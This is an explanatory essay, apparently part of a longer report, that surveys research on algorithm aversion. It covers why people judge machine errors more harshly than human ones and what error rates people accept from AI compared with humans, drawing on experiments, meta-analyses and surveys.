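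The model's mistakes were easy to see. In Study 1 it missed by an average of 23 percentile points in practice, against 27 for the participants. It would have earned $1.78 of a possible $10, and the average participant $1.38. The model came within five points less than a fifth of the time, so it would miss by more than that on about 12 of 15 practice forecasts, and its small lead is hard to spot among so many misses. The experiments therefore can't show how people treat a machine that is right 95 percent of the time. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a large enough lead would probably win people over, but they didn't find out how large it has to be.

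According to a footnote, the researchers ran Study 3b because similar studies before Study 3a had given weaker results. Study 3b had enough participants to rule out chance, and its 14-point drop, with a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 21 points, is probably a safer guide than the 40-point drop in Study 1. The model's lead was also larger in Study 3b. The two studies differ in other ways, including the participants and the number of forecasts at stake, so the smaller drop may have more than one cause.

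Rerunning the original data checks only the arithmetic, but other researchers have since found the same reaction in new participants. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which people also relied less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it err. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst and the same colleagues, people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a small amount. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated that experiment with a different forecasting task, and its results suggest that control matters more than seeing how the model works. Another paper titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* only partly confirmed the benefit of control and reported problems reproducing the earlier results.

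### The same advice with a different label

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below his actual weight. The researchers told half of them it came from an algorithm and the other half it came from other people. Both labels were accurate, since averaging people's guesses is a simple algorithm.

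Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first guess toward the advice. People moved 45 percent of the way when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30 percent when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would typically have moved to 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with the human advice. People also moved further toward advice labeled as an algorithm's when predicting where songs would place in the charts (37 percent of the way against 21) and whether one person would find another attractive (38 against 26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

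The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies had different designs. Logg's participants never learned how accurate the advice was, while Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after watching it miss. Before anyone had seen it miss, most of Dietvorst's participants had bet on the model too. When Logg and colleagues reused the air-passenger task without feedback, 66 percent of participants bet on the algorithm over themselves, and 88 percent bet on it over another participant. Logg and colleagues also object that researchers often cite Dietvorst's 2015 paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, when it was about what happens after people see one err.

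The gap between 66 and 88 percent suggests that some apparent distrust of machines is overconfidence. People who reject a machine in favor of their own judgment might reject a colleague's advice as well. Similarly, 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or a person when forecasting political events. They were less accurate than members of the public who had listened to the algorithm. The experienced auditors who discounted AI-supported advice may have done something similar.

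People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use it too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the human advice was one randomly chosen person's guess, and the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 people's guesses. Participants would have done best to move about halfway toward the one person's guess and all the way to the average. They moved their own guesses 24 percent of the way toward the person's and 34 percent toward the algorithm's, so they relied on the algorithm more but underused its advice by a wider margin.

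### How large an error people forgive

Experiments from MIT suggest that people's willingness to keep using a machine after a mistake depends on the size of the mistake, so better accuracy could help even if it falls short of perfection. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), participants chose between an AI and a human forecaster on statistical prediction tasks. Their aversion to the AI disappeared as its error got smaller or the human's got larger. A later version of the paper adds that participants didn't abandon the AI when they learned that it and the human had made the same error in the past.

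The MIT researchers conclude that people were fairly rational, comparing the AI's error with the error they expected from a human. People still trusted an AI that did worse than they had expected, as long as its error wasn't larger than the one they expected from a human forecaster. But if they expect too much accuracy from humans, this rule will lead them to reject a machine that is better than the people it would replace. Such expectations can be very wrong. Dietvorst's participants thought they could give 17 states their exact rank but managed only 2.

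The MIT result seems to conflict with the behavior of the people in Dietvorst's studies who bet on themselves even after seeing the model beat them. The difference may arise because the MIT researchers told participants how large the earlier errors had been, while Dietvorst's participants had to judge this from 10 or 15 separate forecasts. In *Adapting to the algorithm* (2022), Liang, Sloane and colleagues told participants how accurate an algorithm was and gave them summaries of their own performance. The participants came to rely on the algorithm selectively. If this explanation is right, a buyer who wants staff to judge a tool fairly should give them the tool's error rate and their own as numbers, because a series of examples draws attention mostly to the misses.

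### Hundreds of experiments at once

Reviews that pool many experiments report their results as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). A negative *d* means that people favored the human. For example, if people rate a human adviser or an AI adviser on a seven-point scale and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a *d* of −0.21 means that the AI's average rating is about 0.3 points lower. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human 44 percent of the time.

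*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found a small average preference for humans over AI across 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 people. The effect varies widely. According to the *Descriptive Statistics* published with the paper, the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from −1.20, a strong preference for the human, to +0.78, a fairly strong preference for the AI.

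| Experiments | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| Published 2010–2014 | −0.47 |
| Published 2015–2019 | −0.42 |
| Published from 2020 | −0.12 |
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performs equally well | −0.23 |
| AI performs better | −0.11 |
| Human is an expert | −0.27 |
| Human is not an expert | 0.01 |

The rows on performance bear most directly on how accurate an AI must be. When the AI performed as well as the human, people still preferred the human by about as much as in the average experiment. When the AI was better, that preference was smaller and could not be distinguished from zero. These rows compare different experiments with different tasks, so they are weaker evidence than a single experiment that varied the AI's accuracy. The statistics include no performance comparison for 275 of the 440 effects. The overall figure of −0.21 therefore mostly measures how people feel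 about AI in general, and is weak evidence of how they react after it makes a mistake.

Some of the supposed aversion may come from comparing AI with experts. In four fifths of the effects, the alternative to the AI was a human expert, and a patient who prefers a doctor to a computer may have good reason to trust doctors. When the alternative was a person without special expertise, people had no preference on average.

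Aversion to AI has been shrinking, at least in experiments. Since 2020, people have rated AI's competence about level with humans' (*d* = 0.02), but have still been slightly less inclined to use it (−0.19). Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, a summary from Valenzuela's business school, says the decline has been especially steep since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The published statistics can't confirm this date, because they group all studies from 2020 onward and the newest came out in 2023.

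Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 people to find out when people prefer AI to humans. People preferred the AI (*d* = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than a human and didn't think the task called for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred the human (−0.50). Even when people saw the AI as more capable, they preferred the human for tasks where they wanted personal treatment. The paper's supplement gives an average of −0.43 for those tasks after the researchers removed eight outliers. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor even when an AI is more accurate at identifying skin cancer. Greater accuracy alone may do little to change those patients' preference.

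The two reviews disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted worst to AI in the form of a robot (*d* = −0.83), though this result comes from only 13 effects. Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI, where it existed, was stronger for robots than for software. Subgroup findings like these depend heavily on which experiments a review includes and how it sorts them. The reviews agree more about the overall result. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effects from more than 119,000 people and also found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI.

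### Advice from a chatbot

Most of these experiments used a forecast or a written description of an AI, but a language model can also argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, logic, probability and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for on each question and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others.

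In the third experiment, the final conversation was about a question the student had answered correctly. Students' confidence in these answers averaged 95 percent. The chatbot argued for the wrong answer, and the table shows how many students it persuaded.

| | Chatbot right in the first four conversations | Chatbot wrong in the first four conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
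| Students never learned the right answer | 38% | 48% |

Students who were told the right answers lost much of their trust in a chatbot that kept getting them wrong. Without that feedback, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference to students' trust (the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be chance). In an earlier experiment without feedback, about nine in ten students accepted the chatbot's answer to a question they were unsure of, whether it had been right in every previous conversation or wrong in every one.

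Students relied on the chatbot from the start and lost trust only when they learned of its errors. Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it performed well. In the fourth experiment, students followed language models 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time, and a good record raised trust in the models more than trust in people. So people seem to respond more strongly to a machine's record than to a person's, which is consistent with Dietvorst's results.

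These numbers probably overstate how easily a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers told it to be as persuasive as possible. The questions were also so hard that students working alone in the first experiment got 49 percent right, no better than guessing, so it made sense to listen to an adviser until there was a reason not to.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public on identifying airplanes with advice from an AI. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. The researchers count every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. But Logg's participants also undervalued advice from people, and this experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that people rejected the advice because it came from a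 machine.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that language models rated algorithms as less trustworthy than human experts when asked directly, but tended to pick the algorithm when shown how both had performed. People's ratings can also differ from their bets, as with Dietvorst's participants who were equally confident in both forecasters and chose themselves. Asking people whether they trust AI may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will use it.

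### From a single bet to daily use

Laboratory experiments are good at showing causes but much worse at showing how many people will use a real product. Dietvorst and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so seeing the model's errors must be what put them off it. Of the 440 effects that Zehnle and colleagues pooled, 21 came from field settings and 52 from experiments that gave people a real incentive. They say that effects shrink as experiments become more realistic, but their published statistics only weakly support this. The average effect was −0.16 with incentives and −0.22 without, and −0.25 in the field and −0.21 elsewhere. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance.

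Errors are also easier to see in the laboratory than in practice. Participants typically learn the outcome seconds after a forecast, while a radiologist may not find out for years that a follow-up plan for a lung growth was wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see, and Jones's students who got no feedback behaved that way. People could therefore abandon a tool that makes a few obvious mistakes for one that makes many hidden ones.

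People at work also choose repeatedly between an algorithm and their own judgment, and this may change how they react to mistakes. Lin, in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, studied 221,000 real decisions about insulin doses, in which patients could follow an algorithm's recommendation or their own judgment. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this drop was smaller than the increase in use after their own mistakes. Lin then ran a laboratory experiment to find out why this was the reverse of Dietvorst's result. People reacted more strongly to the algorithm's errors when they chose only once, and to their own errors when they chose repeatedly.

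Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster in advance for all the paid rounds, while the patients could change their minds at the next dose. Staff who can try a tool for a few months, and go back to it after a bad day, are more like the patients. Managers who have to approve or reject a tool after one demonstration, as Elmore's did, are closer to Dietvorst's participants.

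## Experiments on why machine errors are judged more harshly

People who saw Dietvorst's statistical model make forecasting errors became less willing to bet on it, even after seeing it forecast better than they did. Researchers have since tested several explanations, most of which involve people's beliefs about machines, such as the belief that a program will keep repeating a mistake it has made once.

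If such a belief is true, judging the machine more harshly can be sensible. Suppose a clerk and a program each get 4 percent of forms wrong, but the clerk will improve with practice and the program won't. An office choosing between them for the next five years should worry more about the program's errors. If the program would improve too, the same worry could lead the office to the worse choice. Experiments can show that people hold a belief and that it affects their choices, but testing whether it is true requires evidence about the machines.

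### Hoping for an exact answer

A forecast that is off by two feels much worse than a perfect one, but a forecast off by 12 feels hardly worse than one off by 10. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, call this diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error. In nine studies with 4,820 people, they found that this pattern leads people to favor a more variable forecaster with some chance of being almost exactly right.

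Suppose a machine is off by 4 every time, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The person's average error is 5, so the machine is more accurate on average. But if people's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, their average displeasure is √4 = 2 with the machine and ½ × √10 ≈ 1.6 with the person. They would then judge the person more favorably, even though the person's average error is 25 percent larger.

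In experiments described by Chicago Booth, the business school where they worked, Dietvorst and a colleague gave participants forecasting tasks with different amounts of built-in uncertainty. Participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As uncertainty rose, the algorithm was exactly right less often, as any forecaster would be, and more participants chose their own predictions. They did this even when they recognized that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect. Algorithms are usually more consistent than people, but Dietvorst said a human forecaster could make an exceptionally good prediction.

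Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, found the same preference for exactness in 16 preregistered studies with sample sizes fixed in advance. In one, participants saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had and predicted the number on the next. The average was 3.2 and the median was 4, but the most common number was 5, and 68 percent of participants answered within half a petal of 5. Confusion probably doesn't explain this, because in two studies with a short numeracy test, nearly 70 percent of people who got every question right predicted close to a most common value, compared with a third or less of the few who got every question wrong.

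Whether this preference for exact answers is reasonable depends on how losses grow with the size of the error. Someone guessing the combination of a safe gains nothing from being close, so the preference makes sense there. A manager ordering stock loses more with each extra unit of error, and will waste money by picking the forecaster with the best chance of perfection. Many of the tasks on which people compare AI with humans, such as spotting a fracture, have answers that are either right or wrong, so the forecaster most likely to be exactly right is also the most accurate. On those tasks, the preference gives people no reason to reject a more accurate scan reader unless they also misjudge who is more accurate.

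It doesn't fully explain the original results either. In one of Dietvorst's 2015 experiments, most people who had seen both sets of forecasts bet on themselves, even though they expected the model, on average, to be exactly right more often.

The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes Dietvorst and Bharti's conclusion that winning people over in uncertain fields "is not a case of waiting until technology improves". This may be compatible with the MIT experiments, in which aversion disappeared as the AI's error shrank. Nobody can forecast next quarter's sales exactly, so in a field like that the AI's error may never get small enough for aversion to disappear.

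### Believing that machines cannot learn

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, report seven preregistered studies of the belief that people learn from their mistakes and algorithms don't. In part of the first study, about 100 participants rated how well people and algorithms could learn while recommending treatments for a disease, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated people 5.78 and algorithms 4.60. In the second study, participants read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had got 80 percent of personality assessments right. They trusted the psychologist more (4.99 against 4.62) and thought the psychologist much more capable of learning from the errors (5.77 against 4.48).

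The researchers then changed the track record to show improvement: 60 percent right in the first three months, 70 percent in the first six months and 80 percent in the first year. Trust in the algorithm rose from 4.48 to 5.00, level with trust in the psychologist, which barely changed. In a later study, 300 people chose between a psychologist and an algorithm, with a chance of a $1 bonus for picking the accurate one.

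| What people knew about the algorithm | Chose it over the psychologist |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% |
| It had been right 80% of the time | 50.5% |
| It had improved from 60% to 80% over a year | 66.3% |

None of these groups knew the psychologist's record. Telling people about the algorithm's errors nearly doubled support for it, probably because its 80 percent accuracy was better than they had assumed. Dietvorst's participants had seen a model miss most of its forecasts, so mistakes may reduce support for a machine only when they are more frequent than people expect.

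If the figures in the improving record are running totals and the cases arrived evenly, the algorithm must have been right 80 percent of the time in months four to six and 90 percent of the time in the second half of the year. It would then be more accurate now than an algorithm that had been right 80 percent of the time throughout, and anyone who noticed this would have good reason to trust it more, whatever they thought about learning in general.

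Another experiment avoids this problem because it gave no accuracy figures. When 200 people could judge the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to an "algorithm", 43.6 percent left it to the algorithm. When the researchers called it a "machine learning algorithm", 66.7 percent did. The longer name may have suggested better software as well as software that learns, but the 23-point difference shows that some of the distrust had little to do with measured errors.

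If machines couldn't learn, their errors would predict future errors better than people's do, and a harsher reaction would make sense. The belief that they can't is partly true, because a deployed AI model usually stays the same until its developer replaces it. A nurse who corrects it today may see the same mistake tomorrow, whereas a trainee would have remembered. Over a longer period, though, software can improve much faster than people. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, while Panko reports that spreadsheet users hardly improve after their first six months.

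### The advantage of being the usual choice

People may judge machines harshly partly because machines are new. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this by varying whether the human or the algorithm was the established judge. They told 594 people about a fictional college that tested its admissions process on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate. Either a human officer or an algorithm reviewed the applications and missed 16 of those 30.

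Half the participants learned that human officers were the usual judges, and half learned that algorithms were. Both groups learned that the usual judge had done the job for ten years, that 85 percent of the field used the same kind of judge, and that the system depended on it. Participants then rated from 1 to 6 how serious the mistake was and how much continued use concerned them, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

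When humans were the usual judges, people rated the algorithm's failure more harshly than the person's, at 5.01 versus 4.23. When algorithms were the usual judges, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31, mostly because people rated the human more harshly. In a second study of 605 people, which used a test for faulty loudspeakers, the gap shrank from 0.69 to 0.23. By this measure, novelty accounts for 60 to 67 percent of the extra harshness.

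The researchers also asked participants which kind of judge they would recommend for the future. The table shows how many still recommended the kind that had just failed the test.

| Judge that failed | When it was the usual choice | When it was the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Human, admissions | 55.5% | 18.0% |
| Algorithm, admissions | 19.3% | 10.8% |
| Human, loudspeakers | 48.3% | 7.2% |
| Algorithm, loudspeakers | 30.7% | 6.0% |

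Tariq and colleagues conclude that making the algorithm the usual choice cancelled the bias against it in admissions and reversed it for loudspeakers. However, they compare an established algorithm with a newcomer human, and being the usual choice helped humans far more than it helped algorithms. After failing the test, an established human officer kept the support of 55.5 percent of people, compared with 19.3 percent for an established algorithm.

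It can be reasonable to stay with an established judge, because replacing one costs money and ten years of use suggests it works tolerably well. But neither reason makes 16 missed cases more serious when a newcomer misses them. The studies were large and found big effects on recommendations, but the researchers did not preregister them and the cases were fictional. They also changed the judge's history, popularity and importance together, so it is unclear which of these matters. If novelty is a large part of the problem, aversion should fade as AI becomes ordinary. Experiments published since 2020 have found less aversion, which fits that prediction, though better AI could also have caused the decline.

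### From one failure to every machine

People tend to blame a caseworker's bad decision on that caseworker, but an algorithm's bad decision also lowers their opinion of other algorithms. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested this in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story about Arkansas cutting a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make calculation errors, and the second group rated a person doing that job. They rated the algorithm's likelihood of error at 5.32 out of 7 and the person's at 4.84.

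People who worked or had trained in technology reacted in the same way to a story about false fraud accusations (5.30 against 4.78). The gap also remained when all participants learned that 35 to 40 percent of such benefit calculations are wrong anyway, and people who scored higher on a 16-question quiz about AI were no less prone to generalize. How alike people thought the members of each group were did predict the reaction. When the researchers added that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common, the gap fell from 0.89 to 0.19, small enough to be chance.

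Generalizing from one machine's error to others is sensible when the machines are copies. If Kentucky bought the software that Arkansas used, it would get the same faults, whereas hiring a caseworker from Arkansas would bring only one person's habits. Longoni and colleagues note that government agencies mostly use different contractors or build their own systems, so an error in one is weak evidence about the others. This is less true of products built on large language models, because many of them run on the same few models. People's errors can spread too, for example when every caseworker in a state follows the same faulty manual.

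The reaction affects the people a benefit system should serve. Parents and expectant parents who read about an algorithm's errors in calculating family benefits said they would be less likely to apply if their own state used one. They averaged 3.97 on a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, against 2.93 for those who read about a person's errors. Someone who doesn't apply because of another state's faulty software could lose money they are due.

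The effect disappeared when a person was in charge. After reading about the same failure elsewhere, participants rated the risk of error at 5.39 for an algorithm working alone and 4.30 for one that assisted a human decision-maker, apparently because they assumed the person would catch the mistakes. But the ear doctors and radiologists who worked with AI caught only some of its mistakes, so human oversight can reassure people more than it should.

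### Mistakes that a person would not make

A student who can't add 7 and 8 almost certainly can't do calculus, so failing one easy question reveals a lot about a person. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people reason about AI the same way. Participants concluded too much from an AI's failures on tasks people find easy and from its successes on tasks people find hard. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users drew stronger conclusions from unhelpful answers when those answers were less like what a person would say.

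This reasoning is unreliable because the tasks that are hard for AI often differ from those that are hard for people, which is why Schneier and Sanders describe AI errors as scattered across subjects. A language model that miscounts the letters in a word may still summarize a contract well. The same reasoning can also make people trust a machine too much. For instance, they may assume that a model that solves a hard equation can be left to do a simple office task.

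Strange mistakes, such as failures on easy tasks, may change what people think of AI more than how they use it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more. The average bid was 23 cents after those failures and 25 cents after failures on complex diagrams, a difference that could be chance. In a questionnaire, though, people rated AI as less useful to them after failures on simple diagrams.

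Participants bid less for the tool after seeing more failures, but the drop was smaller than it should have been. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure in ten tries, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool did as well on the new diagrams, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents at a 10 percent error rate and 25 cents at a 50 percent error rate, so its value fell by 44 percent while bids fell by only 22 percent. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have expected to do worse than in the demonstration. That could explain why all the bids were low, but it doesn't easily explain why the average bid was only 6 cents higher for a tool that failed once in ten tries than for one that failed half the time.

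People judging a system's safety seem to react strongly to any miss. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track in a series of pictures. They gave it 95.0 out of 100 when it found everyone, 66.2 when it missed someone hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed someone in plain sight, so most of the drop came from missing anyone at all.

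The danger to the missed person mattered more than either. When the AI missed someone who was hard to see, its rating was 36.3 if that person was on the track close to the train, and 81.9 if the person was far away and off the track. Müller had told participants that the AI could only detect people and had no way to judge danger. Their ratings were therefore an unfair measure of how well it detected people, but a sensible one for deciding whether to let it drive a train, because the same miss can kill someone or do no harm. The experiment shows that people don't simply count errors, but it can't show that they judge machines more harshly, because no participant rated a human lookout who had missed the same people. Participants also rated whole sequences lower than the average of the pictures in them, which suggests that a few bad moments outweighed many good ones.

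A fear of severe errors is easier to defend than a dislike of unusual ones. In *To Err is (Not) Human*, Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak (2022) found that people expect AI to make fewer errors than humans but to be more likely to make a severe one. In one study, participants imagined going to an emergency room with stomach pain. They had no preference between a human and an AI for an X-ray with only minor possible errors, but preferred a human for an appendix operation with severe possible errors. Surgery differs from an X-ray in other ways, so severity may not be the only reason for this preference.

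If a machine's mistakes are worse than a person's, it has to make fewer of them to do no more harm overall, so people are right to want a lower error rate from it. But the belief that machine mistakes are worse is largely untested. In OpenAI's comparison with professionals, for example, experts graded how bad GPT-5's work was when it lost to a professional's, but didn't grade the professionals' work in the same way.

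### Blame and intention

People don't always judge machines more harshly than humans, but they did in two scenarios that Hidalgo describes in *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference*. In his experiments, more than 6,000 Americans reacted to short scenarios, half of them reading only about people's actions and half only about machines' actions. In one scenario, a car swerves to avoid a falling tree and runs over a pedestrian. People rated this as more harmful and less moral when the car was driving itself. In the other, an attempt to evacuate a town before a tsunami fails. People rated a human decision-maker positively and a machine negatively.

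The pattern reversed slightly when the harm was unfairness. People judged a human songwriter more harshly than a robot for plagiarizing lesser-known artists, and human recruiters and admissions officers more harshly than machines for biased decisions. Hidalgo's explanation is that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." People judge a driver who swerves less harshly because the driver is trying to avoid an accident, while a person who plagiarizes seems to have done it on purpose.

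The explanation doesn't account for every case. Longoni and colleagues cite other research in which people found it more permissible for an automated vehicle than for a driver to harm a pedestrian. The two sets of results differ for similar accidents, so details of the scenario probably matter as much as the type of harm.

Intentions are a good reason to blame a person more or less. They also help predict behavior, since someone who plagiarizes on purpose is likely to do it again. But the pedestrian's injuries are the same whether a person or a machine was driving, so rating the machine's action as more harmful is a mistake. A city deciding whether to allow self-driving cars needs to know how many people each kind of driver hits, and that count already includes any effect of human drivers' good intentions.

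Thinking about human failings first can also make people more lenient toward machines. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries about discrimination in public-sector hiring. Half answered a question about human recruiters before one about AI, and the rest answered in the opposite order. AI seemed less problematic to those asked about human recruiters first, while those asked about AI first became more critical of the humans. The summary gives no effect sizes, and the questions were about discrimination rather than accuracy.

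Elmore's question about the auditors' accuracy was a reminder of this kind. It was a fair question, but it could have improved the managers' opinion of the tool without giving them any evidence about it. Florian Stoeckel, one of the Exeter researchers, warns that AI's promoters could use the same effect to make a biased system look acceptable. Dietvorst's participants, however, saw their own forecasts go wrong and were no more willing to bet on the model, perhaps because people excuse their own errors more readily than other people's.

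### Mistaken beliefs and real differences

Some of these reasons rest on mistaken beliefs about machines, while others reflect real differences in what an error implies. The evidence that people hold a belief is often stronger than the evidence that it is true.

| Reason for judging the machine harshly | Mistake or real difference? | Evidence that it affects judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Only an exact answer will do | Mistake where losses grow with the size of the error | Strong for forecasts, but nearly all from one researcher and colleagues |
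| Machines can't learn | Real for one installed version, mistaken about later ones | Good, though some studies also changed the machine's apparent accuracy |
| Machines are newcomers | Mistake about seriousness, but switching has real costs | Moderate: large effects in two studies of fictional cases |
| If one fails, others will | Real for copies, often mistaken for separate systems | Good: 13 studies, with effects of around half a point to a point out of 7 |
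| Failing an easy task means failing hard ones | Mostly a mistake | Mixed: it changed expectations more than bids |
| Machine errors are more severe | Real if true, but largely untested | Limited: four studies in a conference abstract |
| Machines have no good intentions | Relevant to blame, not to the size of the harm | Mixed: the direction depends on the scenario |

A buyer can check the real differences between human and machine errors directly. A hospital worried about repeated errors can ask how quickly the vendor fixes the ones staff report. If it worries about shared failures, it can find out whether its backup tool runs on the same model. Comparing severity takes more work because someone has to grade the staff's worst errors on the same scale as the machine's.

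## Surveys of how many errors people would accept

Researchers can infer people's accuracy thresholds from their bets and ratings in experiments, or ask for the number directly in a survey. Lenskjold and colleagues ran such a survey at a Copenhagen hospital in February 2022. Their radiology department had spent almost a year preparing to use software to grade knee osteoarthritis, and on the first day the software got the first patient wrong. The team realized that nobody had decided how often it was allowed to be wrong.

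Staff at a morning meeting answered two questions anonymously on their phones: how often it is acceptable for radiographers and radiologists to make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and how often it is acceptable for AI models to do so.

| | Errors that staff would accept (average) | Errors in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 11.3% | 10–14% |
| AI | 6.8% | 13% |

The staff accepted about as many mistakes from their colleagues as human readers make, but only about half as many from the software as it makes. Applied strictly, these limits would rule out software that was about as accurate as the people it would relieve.

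The poll is weak evidence for a double standard, though. Forty-five people answered both questions, and the researchers removed one of them, who would have accepted 30 percent errors from people and 80 percent from AI. That person may well have misread the question, but based on the published averages, including them would shrink the gap from 4.5 to about 3.3 points, and it would no longer be statistically significant (*p* is about 0.07).

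Everyone also answered the question about people first. In the Exeter survey on hiring, people who thought about human recruiters first were more lenient towards AI, so the opposite order might have given a wider gap in Copenhagen. But answering the two questions one after the other could also have prompted people to give a different number for each. The researchers didn't record anyone's job, so the averages mix the views of radiologists with those of secretaries.

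### The same question in German households

Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, put similar questions to a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. Interviewers read the questions aloud. For example, they asked people to imagine 100 insolvent people and guess how many of them the credit agency Schufa wrongly rates as solvent, and then asked how many such mistakes would be acceptable at most.

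All respondents answered questions about credit scoring. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to answer questions about either computer programs or human experts doing three other jobs: picking suitable job applicants, predicting which offenders will commit another crime, and judging whether someone lives healthily.

People guessed that about one in four algorithmic decisions is wrong, but said they would accept an error rate of only 5 to 7 percent. The gap between the two answers was 14 to 21 percentage points, depending on the task and the type of error.

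Respondents were about as strict with human experts as with algorithms. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from experts than from algorithms, but younger people accepted about four more from algorithms. The clearest sign of a double standard was in hiring, where people accepted slightly fewer errors from algorithms than from personnel managers, even though they expected algorithms to overlook fewer suitable applicants.

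The Copenhagen staff's limit for AI, 6.8 percent, falls within the German range. The two surveys differ mainly in the limits set for people, since the staff allowed their colleagues nearly twice as many errors as the German public allowed anyone. One likely reason is that the staff knew how hard it is to grade a knee, while few members of the public know how often a personnel manager misjudges an applicant. The staff were also judging people they worked with, shortly after the software had failed.

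Question design probably matters too. Each German respondent considered only one kind of judge, so someone who thinks 5 percent sounds strict enough could give that answer for either. The Copenhagen staff had to compare the two, as a manager does when deciding whether to replace one with the other.

The German survey is much larger and assigned people at random, so it is better evidence about the general public. It suggests that most people want very low error rates whether a human or a machine decides, and that they demand at most slightly more of machines. The Copenhagen poll suggests that a larger double standard can exist among people who know the work, but a poll at one meeting in one department can't show how common it is.

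Some systems are also far from meeting the public's limits. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, scores 0.68 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. This means that, given one offender who will reoffend and one who won't, it gives the first a higher risk score 68 percent of the time. Sixty-one percent of respondents gave error estimates that implied a program clearly better than COMPAS.

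Most people probably don't work out what their limits would mean in practice. About 2.1 percent of borrowers in Germany default within a year. On average, respondents required the credit score to catch 20 of every 21 defaulters, and allowed it to flag 58 of every 979 people who would repay. Of the 78 people flagged, 58 would be reliable borrowers, so about three quarters of the alarms would be false. (Rebitschek and colleagues calculated the share separately for each respondent, which gives an average of 37 percent false alarms, probably because people who allowed very few pull it down.)

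The number of errors people would accept also reflected who would suffer from them. Respondents who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to let an algorithm wrongly classify an applicant as suitable. Respondents with higher household incomes accepted fewer errors in credit scoring.

### Accuracy against price, speed and stakes

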